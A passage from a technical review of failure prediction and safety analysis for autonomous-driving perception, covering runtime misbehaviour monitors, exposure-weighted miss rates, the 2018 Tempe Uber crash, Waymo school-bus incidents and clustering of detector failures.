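As written, the second formula measures only the change in average attention, so the score would be zero if attention moved from the road to the trees without changing in total. It still did as well as any score in the tests. ThirdEye compares the highest or mean score in a one-second window with a threshold, which is again the 95th percentile of a gamma distribution fitted to normal driving.

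The test used one steering network in the same simulator and covered 349 failures, all departures from the road. About a third happened in bad weather or light. The rest happened in sunshine and came from 20 "mutants", copies of the network with deliberate faults such as wrongly labelled training data. The table compares ThirdEye's change score with SelfOracle. It uses the highest score in each window and averages over windows one, two and three seconds before the failure. Recall is the share of failures that were predicted, and precision is the share of alarms that were correct.

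| Cause of failure | ThirdEye: recall | Precision | SelfOracle: recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather and light | 100% | 30% | 87% | 23% |
| Moderate weather | 96% | 34% | 98% | 23% |
| Faulty network | 100% | 69% | 74% | 48% |

In moderate weather, SelfOracle found slightly more failures than ThirdEye but raised more false alarms. ThirdEye's advantage was clearest for the faulty networks. One mutant missed a right-hand bend and drove straight on. ThirdEye's score jumped a few seconds before this, while SelfOracle's rose only once the car was off the road and the camera showed unfamiliar scenery.

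The results for mutants may overstate how well ThirdEye predicts failures, because the threshold was set using the intact network. A mutant is a different network with different heatmaps, so a high score may show that the network has changed, not that it is about to fail. Stocco and colleagues attribute the steady scores to a relatively high uncertainty that is always present in these cars. The paper is also inconsistent about whether false alarms were counted in normal laps or in abnormal conditions. Its 5 per cent false-alarm rate for normal driving is the rate used to set the threshold, not a measured result.

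*Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) describes an earlier system in which a second network learns to predict the steering error from heatmaps. The system treats an error above five degrees as unsafe. The network made better predictions from heatmaps than from camera images. This direct supervision requires the correct steering angle for every training image, which ThirdEye does not need.

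### Disagreement between networks

Uncertainty-based predictors measure how much several versions of a network disagree. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, tested Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles. A deep ensemble consists of N networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. If network n steers at angle aₙ and ā is the average angle, the score is the variance

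u = (1/N) Σₙ (aₙ − ā)².

Angles of 2, 3 and 4 degrees give a score of 0.67, while −10, 3 and 16 degrees give 113. As before, the threshold comes from normal driving, and a failure means the car leaves the road.

On more than 250 failures from ThirdEye's dataset, the researchers report detecting 6 to 15 per cent more failures than SelfOracle and ThirdEye. Deep ensembles caught most failures without any false alarms. But ThirdEye's best version detected 99 per cent of failures in its own paper, and a 6 per cent gain over that is impossible. ThirdEye must have done worse in the new comparison, which makes the two sets of results hard to reconcile.

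Both papers judge monitors mainly by the F₃ score, which weights recall more heavily than precision. With precision P and recall R,

F₃ = 10PR / (9P + R).

Grewal and colleagues report a score of 94 per cent for their best method, compared with 85 per cent for the best version of ThirdEye in the earlier paper. A monitor that predicts every failure would score 91 per cent even if half its alarms were false, so the score is a poor measure of how often a driver would be disturbed unnecessarily.

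An ensemble must hold several networks in memory and run all of them on every image. The networks can also agree on a wrong answer. For example, if their shared training data contain no backlit pedestrians, they may all overlook one.

### Classifiers on the detector's features

Introspection methods learn from the detector's actual mistakes. Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, attach a small network to the backbone of an object detector, the layers that turn the image into features. Their method, Layer Feature Attention, works in four steps:

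1. It averages every feature map over the whole image, so that each of the backbone's four stages yields one vector.
2. Learned matrices bring the four vectors to the same length.
3. An attention step gives each stage a weight and mixes the vectors accordingly.
4. A classifier predicts from the mixture whether the detector has missed anything in the frame.

The weight of stage ℓ is

α_ℓ = exp(q·k_ℓ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d),

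where the network computes q and the k's from its vectors and d is their length. The sum also includes an extra vector that collects the information for the classifier.

To train the monitor, Keser and Knoll adapt a detector to a driving dataset and freeze it. They run it on images it has not trained on and label a frame as an error if any annotated vehicle or person lacks a detection of the right class with an IoU of at least 0.5. The monitor learns from these labels and is tested on a third set of images. All the images are real recordings from the KITTI and BDD100K datasets. They do not explain how they chose the alarm threshold.

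AUROC measures how well the scores separate frames with errors from frames without them. The last column of the table is calculated from the published F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) and the shares of missed errors.

| Images | Detector | AUROC | Error frames without an alarm | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | DETR | 91.2% | 21.0% | 98% |
| KITTI | Faster R-CNN | 84.2% | 19.9% | 62% |
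| BDD100K | DETR | 80.5% | 13.2% | 89% |
| BDD100K | Faster R-CNN | 71.6% | 3.1% | 69% |

LFA had the highest AUROC in all four cases, but it did not always give the best alarms. For DETR on KITTI, an older method that reads only the last layer failed to flag only 6.0 per cent of error frames. Keser and Knoll attribute this result to a shortage of error frames. But the older method's published scores are consistent with each other only if at least about 60 per cent of the frames contained a miss. With errors that common, an alarm that was always on would usually be right. The paper gives no false-alarm rate, which would show how much the monitor improves on such an alarm.

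### A monitor that watches several frames

In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) do report false alarms. They monitor a lidar detector called CenterPoint on nuScenes, a set of real driving scenes. They summarise each frame with five statistics per feature map, such as the mean and the maximum, and feed four frames covering 1.5 seconds into a small network. They count an error when the detector misses a road user in a corridor extending 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to each side. This is more relevant to safety than counting misses anywhere in the image.

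In the test scenes, 15.25 per cent of frames contained such a miss. The AUROC was 70.4 per cent, compared with 68.6 per cent for a version that saw one frame at a time. The first two columns below are published results, and the third follows from them and the share of error frames:

| Error frames caught | False alarms among other frames | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% | 27% |
| 80% | 50.2% | 22% |
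| 90% | 64.2% | 20% |
| 95% | 75.9% | 18% |

At the last setting, an alarm raises the chance of a miss only from 15 to 18 per cent. A car that slowed down at every alarm would drive slowly most of the time. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore present the monitor as one signal among several, not as a standalone safety mechanism.

The detector's confidence was even less useful. A monitor that raised an alarm when the highest confidence in the frame was low reached an AUROC of 43.6 per cent, worse than guessing. This is probably because frames with missed objects tend to contain more objects, and one of them usually gets a high score.

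The researchers also trained versions to predict a miss in a later frame. With a slightly weaker set of features, the AUROC was 69.2 per cent for the current frame, 68.7 per cent for 1.5 seconds ahead and 66.8 per cent for 2.5 seconds ahead. The later misses may be predictable partly because the detector often still misses an object a second after first missing it.

### Do internal features add anything?

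A monitor that reads a model's internal features may only be using information that is also available from the model's outputs. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, tested this on LaneSegNet, which maps lanes from camera images, and VAD, which plans the car's path. For each model, they trained one monitor on internal features, one on outside information and one on both. The outside information was the predicted lanes for LaneSegNet, and the car's motion, driving command and planned path for VAD.

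| Failure to predict | Internal features: AUROC | Outside information | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaneSegNet's lanes off by more than 0.5 m on average | 78.0% | 82.5% | 81.1% |
| VAD's path off by more than 2 m on average | 86.8% | 92.4% | 91.7% |
| VAD's path touches the road boundary | 78.0% | 81.8% | 80.2% |

Adding internal features never produced a statistically clear improvement. The second row is partly circular because the planned path is both an input and part of the definition of failure. The third row mostly avoids this circularity because the monitor has no map of the boundary. Advani and colleagues do not claim that the result holds for all networks, and their lane test excludes missed lanes. Still, the comparison raises doubts about LFA, which was tested against only one output-based method, a monitor using confidence scores. On BDD100K with DETR, that method reached 79.8 per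 cent, against LFA's 80.5.

A monitor can also achieve a high AUROC by recognising the driving situation. The driving command alone predicted whether VAD would head in the wrong direction with an AUROC of 79.5 per cent, because such errors are rare on straight roads and common in turns. Within sharp turns, all the monitors performed close to chance.

Suppose the car is turning in 20 per cent of frames, and errors occur in 40 per cent of those frames and 5 per cent of the others. A monitor that only recognises turns would then have an AUROC of about 77 per cent, even though it cannot distinguish turns with errors from turns without them.

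### New weather, new detectors and real roads

Changed weather raised SelfOracle's false alarms from 4.6 to 11.9 per cent of windows at the same threshold. The simulator tests cover only a few tracks, which the car had already driven in sunshine. On public roads, an autoencoder would keep processing images of streets that were not in its training data, and it would classify many as abnormal even if the steering network handled them well.

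LFA and TRIM were developed on real recordings, but neither paper trains a monitor on one dataset and tests it on another. BDD100K includes varied weather and light, but Keser and Knoll give only overall scores for it. LFA also needs retraining for each detector, and its AUROC on the same BDD100K images was nine points lower for Faster R-CNN than for DETR. TRIM's results come from one detector and one dataset.

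It is also unclear how much a warning would help. Stocco and Calzana evaluated SelfOracle on recorded images, and both their paper and the ThirdEye paper leave recovery manoeuvres to future work. An alarm counts as correct in these tests if a failure followed, whether or not the car could have prevented it.

### What an engineer can learn from an alarm

If SelfOracle raises an alarm just before the car meets the woman in the low sun, the engineer learns that the image differs from the training laps. The autoencoder's error map may mark the glare, but it would mark it even if the steering network handled glare perfectly.

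With ThirdEye, the engineer can open the heatmap behind the score and may see, for example, that the sky influenced the steering more than the lane did. The score alone does not distinguish unfamiliar weather from a faulty network, and Stocco and colleagues want a predictor to respond to both. If ThirdEye raises an alarm and SelfOracle does not, the network may be at fault, since the image itself looks normal.

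An alarm from LFA or TRIM applies to the whole frame and does not identify the missed object. LFA's weights offer some further explanation. With Faster R-CNN, stage 2 received a weight of 0.50 on KITTI and stage 3 a weight of 0.67 on BDD100K, while the first stage received very little weight. Keser and Knoll suggest that later features are more reliable when weather and light vary.

These weights show which stages the monitor relies on, but they don't explain why the detector failed. When the researchers gave all stages equal weight on KITTI, the AUROC fell only from 84.2 to 82.0 per cent, although the share of error frames without an alarm rose from 19.9 to 27.8 per cent. An engineer cannot infer from a high weight for stage 2 that low sun, dark clothing or a parked car was the problem. A monitor made of readable rules about the scene could at least identify such a condition. The engineer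 would still have to save the frame and analyse it afterwards to establish that the detector missed the woman because of the light.

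## Why single incidents and extremes do not describe the operating domain

Working out why a detector missed a pedestrian in low sun explains one encounter. The manufacturer also needs to know how many pedestrians the detector will miss across the whole operational design domain (ODD), which depends on how common each condition is and how often the detector fails in it.

### Exposure times miss rate

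Divide the ODD into conditions that don't overlap and together cover all of it. If eᵢ is the exposure of condition i, here its share of all encounters with pedestrians, and mᵢ is the miss rate in that condition, the miss rate over the whole ODD is

R = Σᵢ eᵢ mᵢ.

Suppose a city has four conditions (the numbers are invented):

| Condition | Exposure | Miss rate | Exposure × miss rate | Share of all misses |
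|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 70% | 0.5% | 0.35% | 25% |
| Dry night | 20% | 2% | 0.40% | 29% |
| Rainy day | 8% | 3% | 0.24% | 17% |
| Rainy night | 2% | 20% | 0.40% | 29% |
| Total | 100% | | 1.39% | 100% |

The detector's miss rate is ten times as high on rainy nights as on dry ones, but dry nights are ten times as common, so both contribute the same number of misses. If the developers made the detector perfect on rainy nights, it would still miss 0.99 per cent of pedestrians. Halving the miss rate in dry weather, by day and by night, would bring the overall rate down to 1.02 per cent, which is nearly as good, with no improvement on rainy nights.

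The total also changes with the exposures. In a wetter city with 60 per cent dry days, 18 per cent dry nights, 16 per cent rainy days and 6 per cent rainy nights, the same detector would miss 2.34 per cent of pedestrians.

This sum counts every miss equally, although some are more dangerous than others. If a miss on a rainy night were three times as likely to injure someone as a miss in any other condition, rainy nights would account for 55 per cent of the injuries instead of 29. Estimating injuries therefore requires the probability that a miss injures someone in each condition, as well as the exposure and the miss rate.

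### What one incident or one extreme contributes

One missed pedestrian on a rainy night shows only that the detector's miss rate on rainy nights is above zero. The rate could be 20 per cent or 0.02 per cent. A heatmap may show that reflections on the wet road lowered the detector's score for that pedestrian, but not how many other pedestrians have reflections around them.

In October 2025, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation after a media report that one robotaxi from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, had driven around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. In the opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA noted that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week. Partly for this reason, it judged that similar incidents had probably happened before. The video of the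 incident could not have supported that conclusion without the mileage.

In the example, a search for the worst condition finds the 20 per cent miss rate on rainy nights, the largest of the four. The overall miss rate cannot be higher than this, but its true value, 1.39 per cent, is far lower. If the developers also know that rainy nights make up 2 per cent of encounters, they can work out that the overall rate is at least 0.4 per cent, but it could still be anything from there to 20 per cent.

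### How searches produce extremes

Some test methods find extremes because they set every parameter to its limit, which tests only the corners of the parameter space. If five independent parameters are each near their limits in 5 per cent of driving, all five are near their limits at once in about one three-millionth of driving. The true share may be much higher because real parameters are not independent (rain and darkness are both more common in winter), but these tests don't measure that share.

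Simulation offers a more elaborate way. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, reviewed 86 papers on methods that look for scenarios with a potential risk of harm. One common approach is to let an optimiser, a program that searches for the highest value of some score, choose the tests:

1. The developers describe a scenario with ranges of parameters. A pedestrian might step off the kerb 10 to 60 metres ahead of the car, for example, with the sun between 0 and 60 degrees above the horizon.
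2. A simulator runs the scenario with some choice of values θ and computes a criticality score C(θ), which might be high if the car comes close to hitting her.
3. The optimiser picks new values near those that scored highest, and the simulator runs again.

After many rounds, the optimiser returns a scenario close to

θ* = argmax C(θ).

The formula has no term for how often θ occurs on the road. The optimiser places most of its runs near failures it has already found, so if 400 of 1,000 runs end in a collision, it does not follow that the car would hit 40 per cent of such pedestrians.

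Whether a team finds a failure also depends on how many scenarios it tries. Suppose one in 1,000 random scenarios leads to a failure. A team that tries 100 has about a 10 per cent chance of finding a failure, and a team that tries 5,000 has about a 99 per cent chance, so the second team's car is likely to look worse even if the two cars are identical.

Developers may also rank recorded frames by anomaly score or by loss, which has a similar effect. Loss is the number that training is meant to reduce, and it is high when an output is far from its label. Every detector has a worst hundred frames, however good it is overall, so those frames alone do not show how well it performs across the operating domain.

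The anomaly score is also based on the wrong distribution for measuring exposure. Schmidt and colleagues distinguish the "target" distribution, which covers everything a car may meet, from the "observed" distribution of the collected data. They define a corner case using only the observed distribution, but exposure is a property of the target distribution. Fog that is common on the road but absent from the data gets a high score, as does an object that no car will ever meet again.

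### The error rate among cases nobody selected

Suppose a method selects a share s of all encounters for inspection. If r_S is the miss rate among the selected encounters and r_U the miss rate among the rest, then

R = s · r_S + (1 − s) · r_U.

Inspecting the selected encounters gives their miss rate, r_S, but not the miss rate among the rest, r_U. Suppose developers select 1 per cent of encounters and find that the detector missed the pedestrian in 30 per cent of them. These misses contribute 0.3 percentage points to the overall miss rate, R. If R is 1.39 per cent, as in the example, r_U is 1.1 per cent, and 78 per cent of all misses are in recordings that nobody opened. If r_U were zero, the selection would contain every miss, but the selected frames would look the same.

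Selections this small are normal in the industry. Tech Brew reports that Laura Major, the chief executive of the robotaxi company Motional, said in January 2026 that less than 1 per cent of the driving data its fleet collects is helpful. Motional built a system called Omnitag to find that part automatically. This makes sense for choosing training data, because most recordings show nothing new. To estimate a miss rate, however, the developers would also need to check at least a random sample of the rest.

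A collection that contains only failures can also mislead about their causes. In the four-condition example, 58 per cent of the misses happen at night. An analyst who sees only the misses can't tell whether the detector is worse at night or most encounters happen then. Only 22 per cent of encounters are at night, so the detector is worse then, but the analyst needs to count the pedestrians it detected as well as those it missed to find this out.

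### The cost of measuring a rare condition

To measure a miss rate, developers need a sample that includes successes. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of n independent encounters without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent, this chance must be at most 5 per cent for p = 0.01:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.07

The developers need 299 encounters without a miss. If the detector misses one pedestrian, they need 473 encounters in total to make the same claim.

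If the condition is a rainy night, with an exposure of 2 per cent, the team needs about 15,000 random encounters on average to collect 299 on rainy nights. It can save effort by driving only on rainy nights, but then it must estimate the exposure another way.

The encounters must be independent, but video frames are not. A camera that films one pedestrian for 15 seconds at 20 frames a second records 300 frames. These frames are much closer to one encounter than to 300, because the pedestrian's clothing, the light and the background hardly change.

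Even a detector with a true miss rate of 0.5 per cent, half the permitted rate, usually fails the test, because it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 encounters without a miss.

The number of encounters needed grows quickly as developers distinguish more conditions. Five properties with three values each, such as dry, damp and wet, give 243 combinations. Testing each combination with 299 encounters takes 72,657 in total, and far more if the developers have to wait for rare combinations to occur.

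Estimating the total R takes much less data than estimating its parts. In a random sample of 15,000 encounters, the developers in the example would measure 1.39 per cent with a margin of about 0.2 percentage points. That figure would hold for this city and this detector, but the developers couldn't tell from it what to improve or what to expect in a wetter city.

### Rare events and heavy tails

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same formula to road deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). To show with 95 per cent confidence that automated cars cause fewer deaths than the US average of 1.09 per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. Zhang and colleagues also call validation by mileage infeasible.

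Fleets have since grown enough to weaken this objection. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, and at two million miles a week, a fleet covers 275 million miles in about two years and eight months. But the software changes much faster than that, and one version's record may not apply to the next. The school-bus fault described below came with a software release that Waymo deployed widely in mid-September 2025 and began to replace in early November. At two million miles a week, cars running that release would have driven about 14 million miles in that time.

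Another difficulty is that there may be a great many kinds of rare situations. In a heavy-tailed distribution, rare events together make up a risk too large to ignore. Koopman compares this to estimating lottery payouts from a sample of a million tickets, which will probably contain no prize of a million dollars or more, although those prizes matter most to players.

If 10,000 kinds of strange situation each occurred once in ten million encounters, together they would occur once in every 1,000. A fleet that recorded a million encounters would meet about 950 of these kinds. If the developers fixed all 950, about 90 per cent of the kinds would remain, and none of those would be in their records. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how heavy the real tail of rare situations is. Ed Olson, the chief executive of the automated-driving company May Mobility, told Tech Brew that trying to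 collect every edge case "doesn't work very well" because new ones keep turning up.

The heavy tail is also a problem for the sum of exposure times miss rate. A team that estimates R from a million encounters has no estimate for situations that did not occur among them, and if those situations are severe, the estimate of harm will be too low. A random sample represents ordinary conditions well, and a deliberate search may find dangerous conditions that the sample lacks, so developers have reason to use both.

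### Conditions in words and in pixels

The conditions in the sum are human categories such as "rainy night", but a network works on arrays of numbers. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, argue that relying too much on the human description leads to false confidence. Conditions that are hard for people, such as fog and rain, are not necessarily hard for a network. In one of their pictures, the detector YOLOv5 mistook street art on a building for a bus, though few ODD descriptions include street art.

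They propose querying the network to find out which inputs it actually works on, then translating the answer into terms that safety engineers can use. They do not test the idea and say they are unsure how feasible it is. Zhang and colleagues see a related problem with human descriptions, because they know of no method that defines an operational design domain completely. It may therefore be unclear whether a failure happened inside the domain.

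The sum remains correct however the developers divide the ODD, as long as the sample reflects the real mix of encounters within each condition. It can become wrong if that mix changes. Suppose the 2 per cent miss rate on dry nights combines a rate of 11 per cent for the tenth of people who wear dark coats with 1 per cent for everyone else. In winter, when 30 per cent wear dark coats, the miss rate on dry nights doubles to 4 per cent. The weather and the time of day are the same as before, so the developers could not predict the increase from the ODD description.

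### Tempe, 2018

Official records of real failures show how much a single incident can reveal and whether the perception module was at fault. In March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported that it was night and that the road was dry and had street lighting. Uber allowed tests at up to 45 mph, by day and by night, in most weather except heavy rain and snow. The car was travelling at about 44 mph, so none of these conditions was extreme by the description of its operational design domain (ODD).

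The car's records contain the following sequence:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
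| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. It could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only if it had continuously classified them as a pedestrian, and it never classified the woman as one. It therefore treated her as standing still or moving along the road while she walked across it.

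The system detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, when avoiding her would have taken harder braking than its limits allowed. It then did not brake for one second, a delay Uber had added because it feared false alarms. The design ruled out emergency braking that would only make a collision less severe, so the system then sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

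The perception module was only partly at fault. It detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, so a test that checks only positions would not count a miss. Its wrong classifications of her were misperceptions, but they need not have been fatal. The car was still about 48 metres away 2.5 seconds before impact, and it could have stopped in about 42 metres within its own limits of a 7 m/s² deceleration and a gradual build-up to it. A system that kept her earlier positions might have predicted her path in time, and Uber later changed the software to keep them.

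Ryan and McDermid cite the crash as an example of a network's lack of understanding, but this leaves out much of what the investigators found. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, because her phone distracted her, as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor. A heatmap could have helped explain why the lidar data looked like a bicycle, but it could not have revealed the rule that deleted the pedestrian's track or the one-second delay.

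To measure exposure, the investigators also asked the city to count pedestrians and cyclists along about 500 feet of the road, where some 16,800 northbound vehicles passed each day. The city counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists in 24 hours, though the NTSB notes that a nearby concert probably raised the count. To estimate how often Uber's cars would have failed in this way, an analyst would also need to know how often the classification of a crossing pedestrian changed, which can't be determined from one crash.

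### School buses, 2025 and 2026

Waymo's cars were involved in many school bus incidents, which did not all have the same cause. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that displays its stop signals. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo, mentions 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented by late November 2025. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports six more in Atlanta. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

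Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had stopped or were stopping for the bus, so they had evidently detected it. They also had a function meant to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After a new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, the software classified some cars as being in the bus's way, and they moved off. The fault was in prediction and decision, so even perfect detection of school buses would not have prevented it.

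Waymo's engineers found the fault while analysing an increase in how often cars passed stopped school buses. The company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November. It knew of 12 citations connected with the fault and of no collisions.

A later incident looked similar but happened differently. NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a Waymo car that stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January 2026, in clear, dry daylight. The car sent a remote human assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

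Perception may have played a part here, since the car had to ask a remote assistant. But the immediate error was human, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. Koopman makes the general point that a car cannot correct a remote assistant who gives a wrong answer. Fixing the recalled function would not have prevented this incident. The label "passed a school bus" covers at least two different failures, and explaining one did not explain the other.

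In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether Waymo's update had worked. Claims Journal reports that most of the school bus violations came after November 2025, when the company said the update was complete, and that NHTSA has not yet determined their causes. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The lack of citations is hard to interpret without knowing how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars met in that time. Schools are closed for much of the summer, and a car gets a citation only if somebody records the violation.

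Waymo also told FOX 7 Austin that it had collected data on light patterns with the school district (*Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*). This suggests recognising the signals was at least a possible concern.

Other recall reports mention perception more directly, though none isolates it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* covers Waymo cars that hit chains and gates because of how the system detected the object or how it responded to the detection. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), cars drove at speed into motorway construction zones because they prioritised avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both. Counting either all or none of these recalls as perception failures would therefore misstate the detector's share.

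### When one failure is enough

Developers don't always need a failure rate. If a car drives past a school bus while children are crossing, developers should find and fix the cause whether this happens once in a hundred encounters or once in a million. Koopman argues that they should fix an edge case when they first see it, before it leads to a news story, and that a dangerous event is a safety problem even if nobody gets hurt. One failure also refutes a claim that the system always stops for school buses.

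A single incident can expose a fault that affects the whole ODD. Uber's software discarded the track of every object whose classification changed, in any weather and at any hour. Once investigators had found that rule, they knew it applied elsewhere without needing a sample of other situations. They could generalize this way because a programmer had written the rule. A network's weights contain no such explicit rule, so an explanation of why it missed one pedestrian is only a hypothesis about other cases, which the developers have to test.

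If performance only gets worse as a condition becomes more severe, a system that passes a test at the extreme should also pass in milder conditions. For example, a car that can stop in time on ice can also stop in time on a wet road. Schmidt and colleagues' fog tests fit this pattern, since segmentation got steadily worse as the fog thickened. Koopman's damp road example does not fit it, because a system trained on dry and wet roads may handle both and still fail on a damp one.

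Difficult scenes also make good regression tests, which developers repeat after every change to check that the software still works as before. Rerunning a stored recording of the woman in the low sun takes little effort. If the new version misses her and the old one found her, developers can learn that something has got worse before the release reaches the road. The test is useful for this regardless of how common low sun is.

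Passing a test on recorded scenes is weaker evidence than failing one, especially once the developers have trained the network on those scenes or similar ones. The network may then handle the recordings and still miss other people in low sun. Waymo reported that its school-bus update had passed validation before deployment, and the regulator is now investigating why its cars kept driving past school buses afterwards.

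## Grouping failures to find recurring weaknesses

Developers can rerun a stored recording to check whether one known failure has come back. To decide what to repair, they also need to group related failures, so they look for what many of them have in common.

Suppose a detector misses 500 of 10,000 labelled road users, or 5 per cent. These road users include 200 pedestrians in dark clothing at dusk, and the detector misses 40 of them, or 20 per cent, which is four times the average. A subset like this, whose members share a describable property, is called a slice. If developers reduced the slice's miss rate to 5 per cent, the detector would miss 30 fewer pedestrians and its overall miss rate would fall to 4.7 per cent.

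The 40 misses are unlikely to be due to chance. If the detector had an independent 5 per cent chance of missing each of the 200 pedestrians, it would miss 40 or more in less than one in a trillion samples. But if the 200 objects are 20 people filmed ten times each, and the detector either detects or misses all ten images of a person, the evidence amounts to only 4 misses in 20. At least that many would occur by chance in 1.6 per cent of samples.

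### Clustering heatmaps

Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, group failing images by what the network relied on. Their method, HUDD, works as follows:

1. For each failing image, a program computes heatmaps of the network's internal layers, which show how much each neuron contributed to the output.
2. It measures the distance between every two heatmaps A and B of the same layer, d(A, B) = √( Σᵢⱼ (Aᵢⱼ − Bᵢⱼ)² ).
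3. A clustering algorithm starts with every image in its own cluster and merges similar clusters step by step. The program does this for every layer and keeps the layer with the tightest clusters.
4. An engineer looks at a few images from each cluster and names what they have in common.
5. The engineer supplies a pool of new, unlabelled images. The program picks those closest to the clusters, people label them, and the network trains again with them.

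For example, if heatmaps covered only three neurons, (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.8, 0.2, 0) would be 0.14 apart, while (0, 0.1, 0.9) would be 1.27 from the first. Clustering would therefore merge the first two images first. Fahmy and colleagues use heatmaps from internal layers because details such as the background may not affect them.

Tests of HUDD on six networks, with between 506 and 5,371 failing images to cluster, produced 11 to 20 clusters. The main industrial example is a gaze detector from the supplier IEE, which sorts images of a driver's eyes into eight directions. It may fail when the driver's head is turned so far that one eye is barely visible. Such images were rare in the simulated test set, so the average accuracy could hide the problem. Retraining with the selected images raised accuracy by up to 30.24 percentage points, more than the comparison methods did. *HUDD* (Fahmy, Pastore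 and Briand, 2022) presents the method as a tool and reports that it found all the distinct causes of error in the automotive networks studied. These gains may not carry over to pedestrian detection, however, because images of a driver are easier to interpret than street scenes.

The heatmaps may not be necessary. In *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023) compared 99 ways of clustering failures on six tasks, including gaze detection, steering and finding a child left in a car. They planted causes of failure, such as poor lighting or a badly configured camera, so that they could check the clusters against known causes. The best method used a general-purpose network to extract features from each image, compressed them and looked for dense groups. On average, 94.3 per cent of the images in a cluster shared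 a cause, and the clusters covered 96.7 per cent of the causes. The method found even causes behind fewer than a tenth of the failures. But some planted causes, such as poor lighting, change how an image looks, which favours methods that group images by appearance.

In one of Attaoui and colleagues' examples, a cluster contains images of child seats with a bag in them. Engineers can add such images to the training data or, if that doesn't help, fit a radar.

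Both kinds of clustering use only failures, so they give no error rate. For example, a cluster might contain 40 pedestrians that the detector missed at dusk, but not the 160 it found. Attaoui and colleagues leave engineers to judge from experience how likely each situation is.

### Slices that nobody can name

Slice discovery methods also use the images that the network got right. Many of them turn each image into a vector of features and search for regions of the feature space where errors are common. Spotlight takes the features from the last layers of the network under test. DOMINO and SVM-FD take them from CLIP, a vision-language model, and generate a description of each slice.

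A region of feature space may not correspond to anything a person can describe. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) tested the three methods on a classifier that had to recognise a person in 202,599 photographs of celebrities. People had labelled the photographs with attributes such as hats and beards, so the researchers could calculate which combinations were truly the weakest. The classifier often mistook people in hats for objects. The table describes the worst slice each method found. Overlap is the number of images in both the slice and one of the five weakest combinations, divided by the number in either.

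| Method | Images | Error rate | Overlap | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOMINO | 11,726 | 62% | 0.13 to 0.24 | 64% |
| Spotlight | 4,050 | 92% | 0.31 to 0.32 | 33% |
| SVM-FD | 2,642 | 43% | 0.11 to 0.16 | 24% |

A slice can easily have a high error rate without explaining the failures, since a slice containing every failure would have a rate of 100 per cent. DOMINO's descriptions of its worst slice included "a photo of the vocalist person", which gives a developer little idea of what images to collect. Spotlight offers no descriptions. SVM-FD correctly named hats, but not the attributes that made the error worse when combined with hats.

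The comparison puts these methods at a disadvantage because it defines the correct slices by a list of attributes that the methods are not given. Gannamaneni and colleagues acknowledge that a slice that overlaps little with the correct ones may reveal a real weakness outside the list. But collecting more such images requires first recognising what they have in common.

### Tags chosen by experts

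Gannamaneni and colleagues avoid the naming problem by fixing the names first. Experts choose dimensions such as age, clothing colour and occlusion. CLIP tags each pedestrian along most of them, and some tags, such as occlusion, come with the dataset. A search algorithm called SliceLine then examines every tag and every pair of tags. With nine two-valued dimensions, there are 18 single tags and 144 pairs, or 162 slices. SliceLine ranks them by

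score = 0.95 · (e_S − e_D)/e_D − 0.05 · (n_D − n_S)/n_S,

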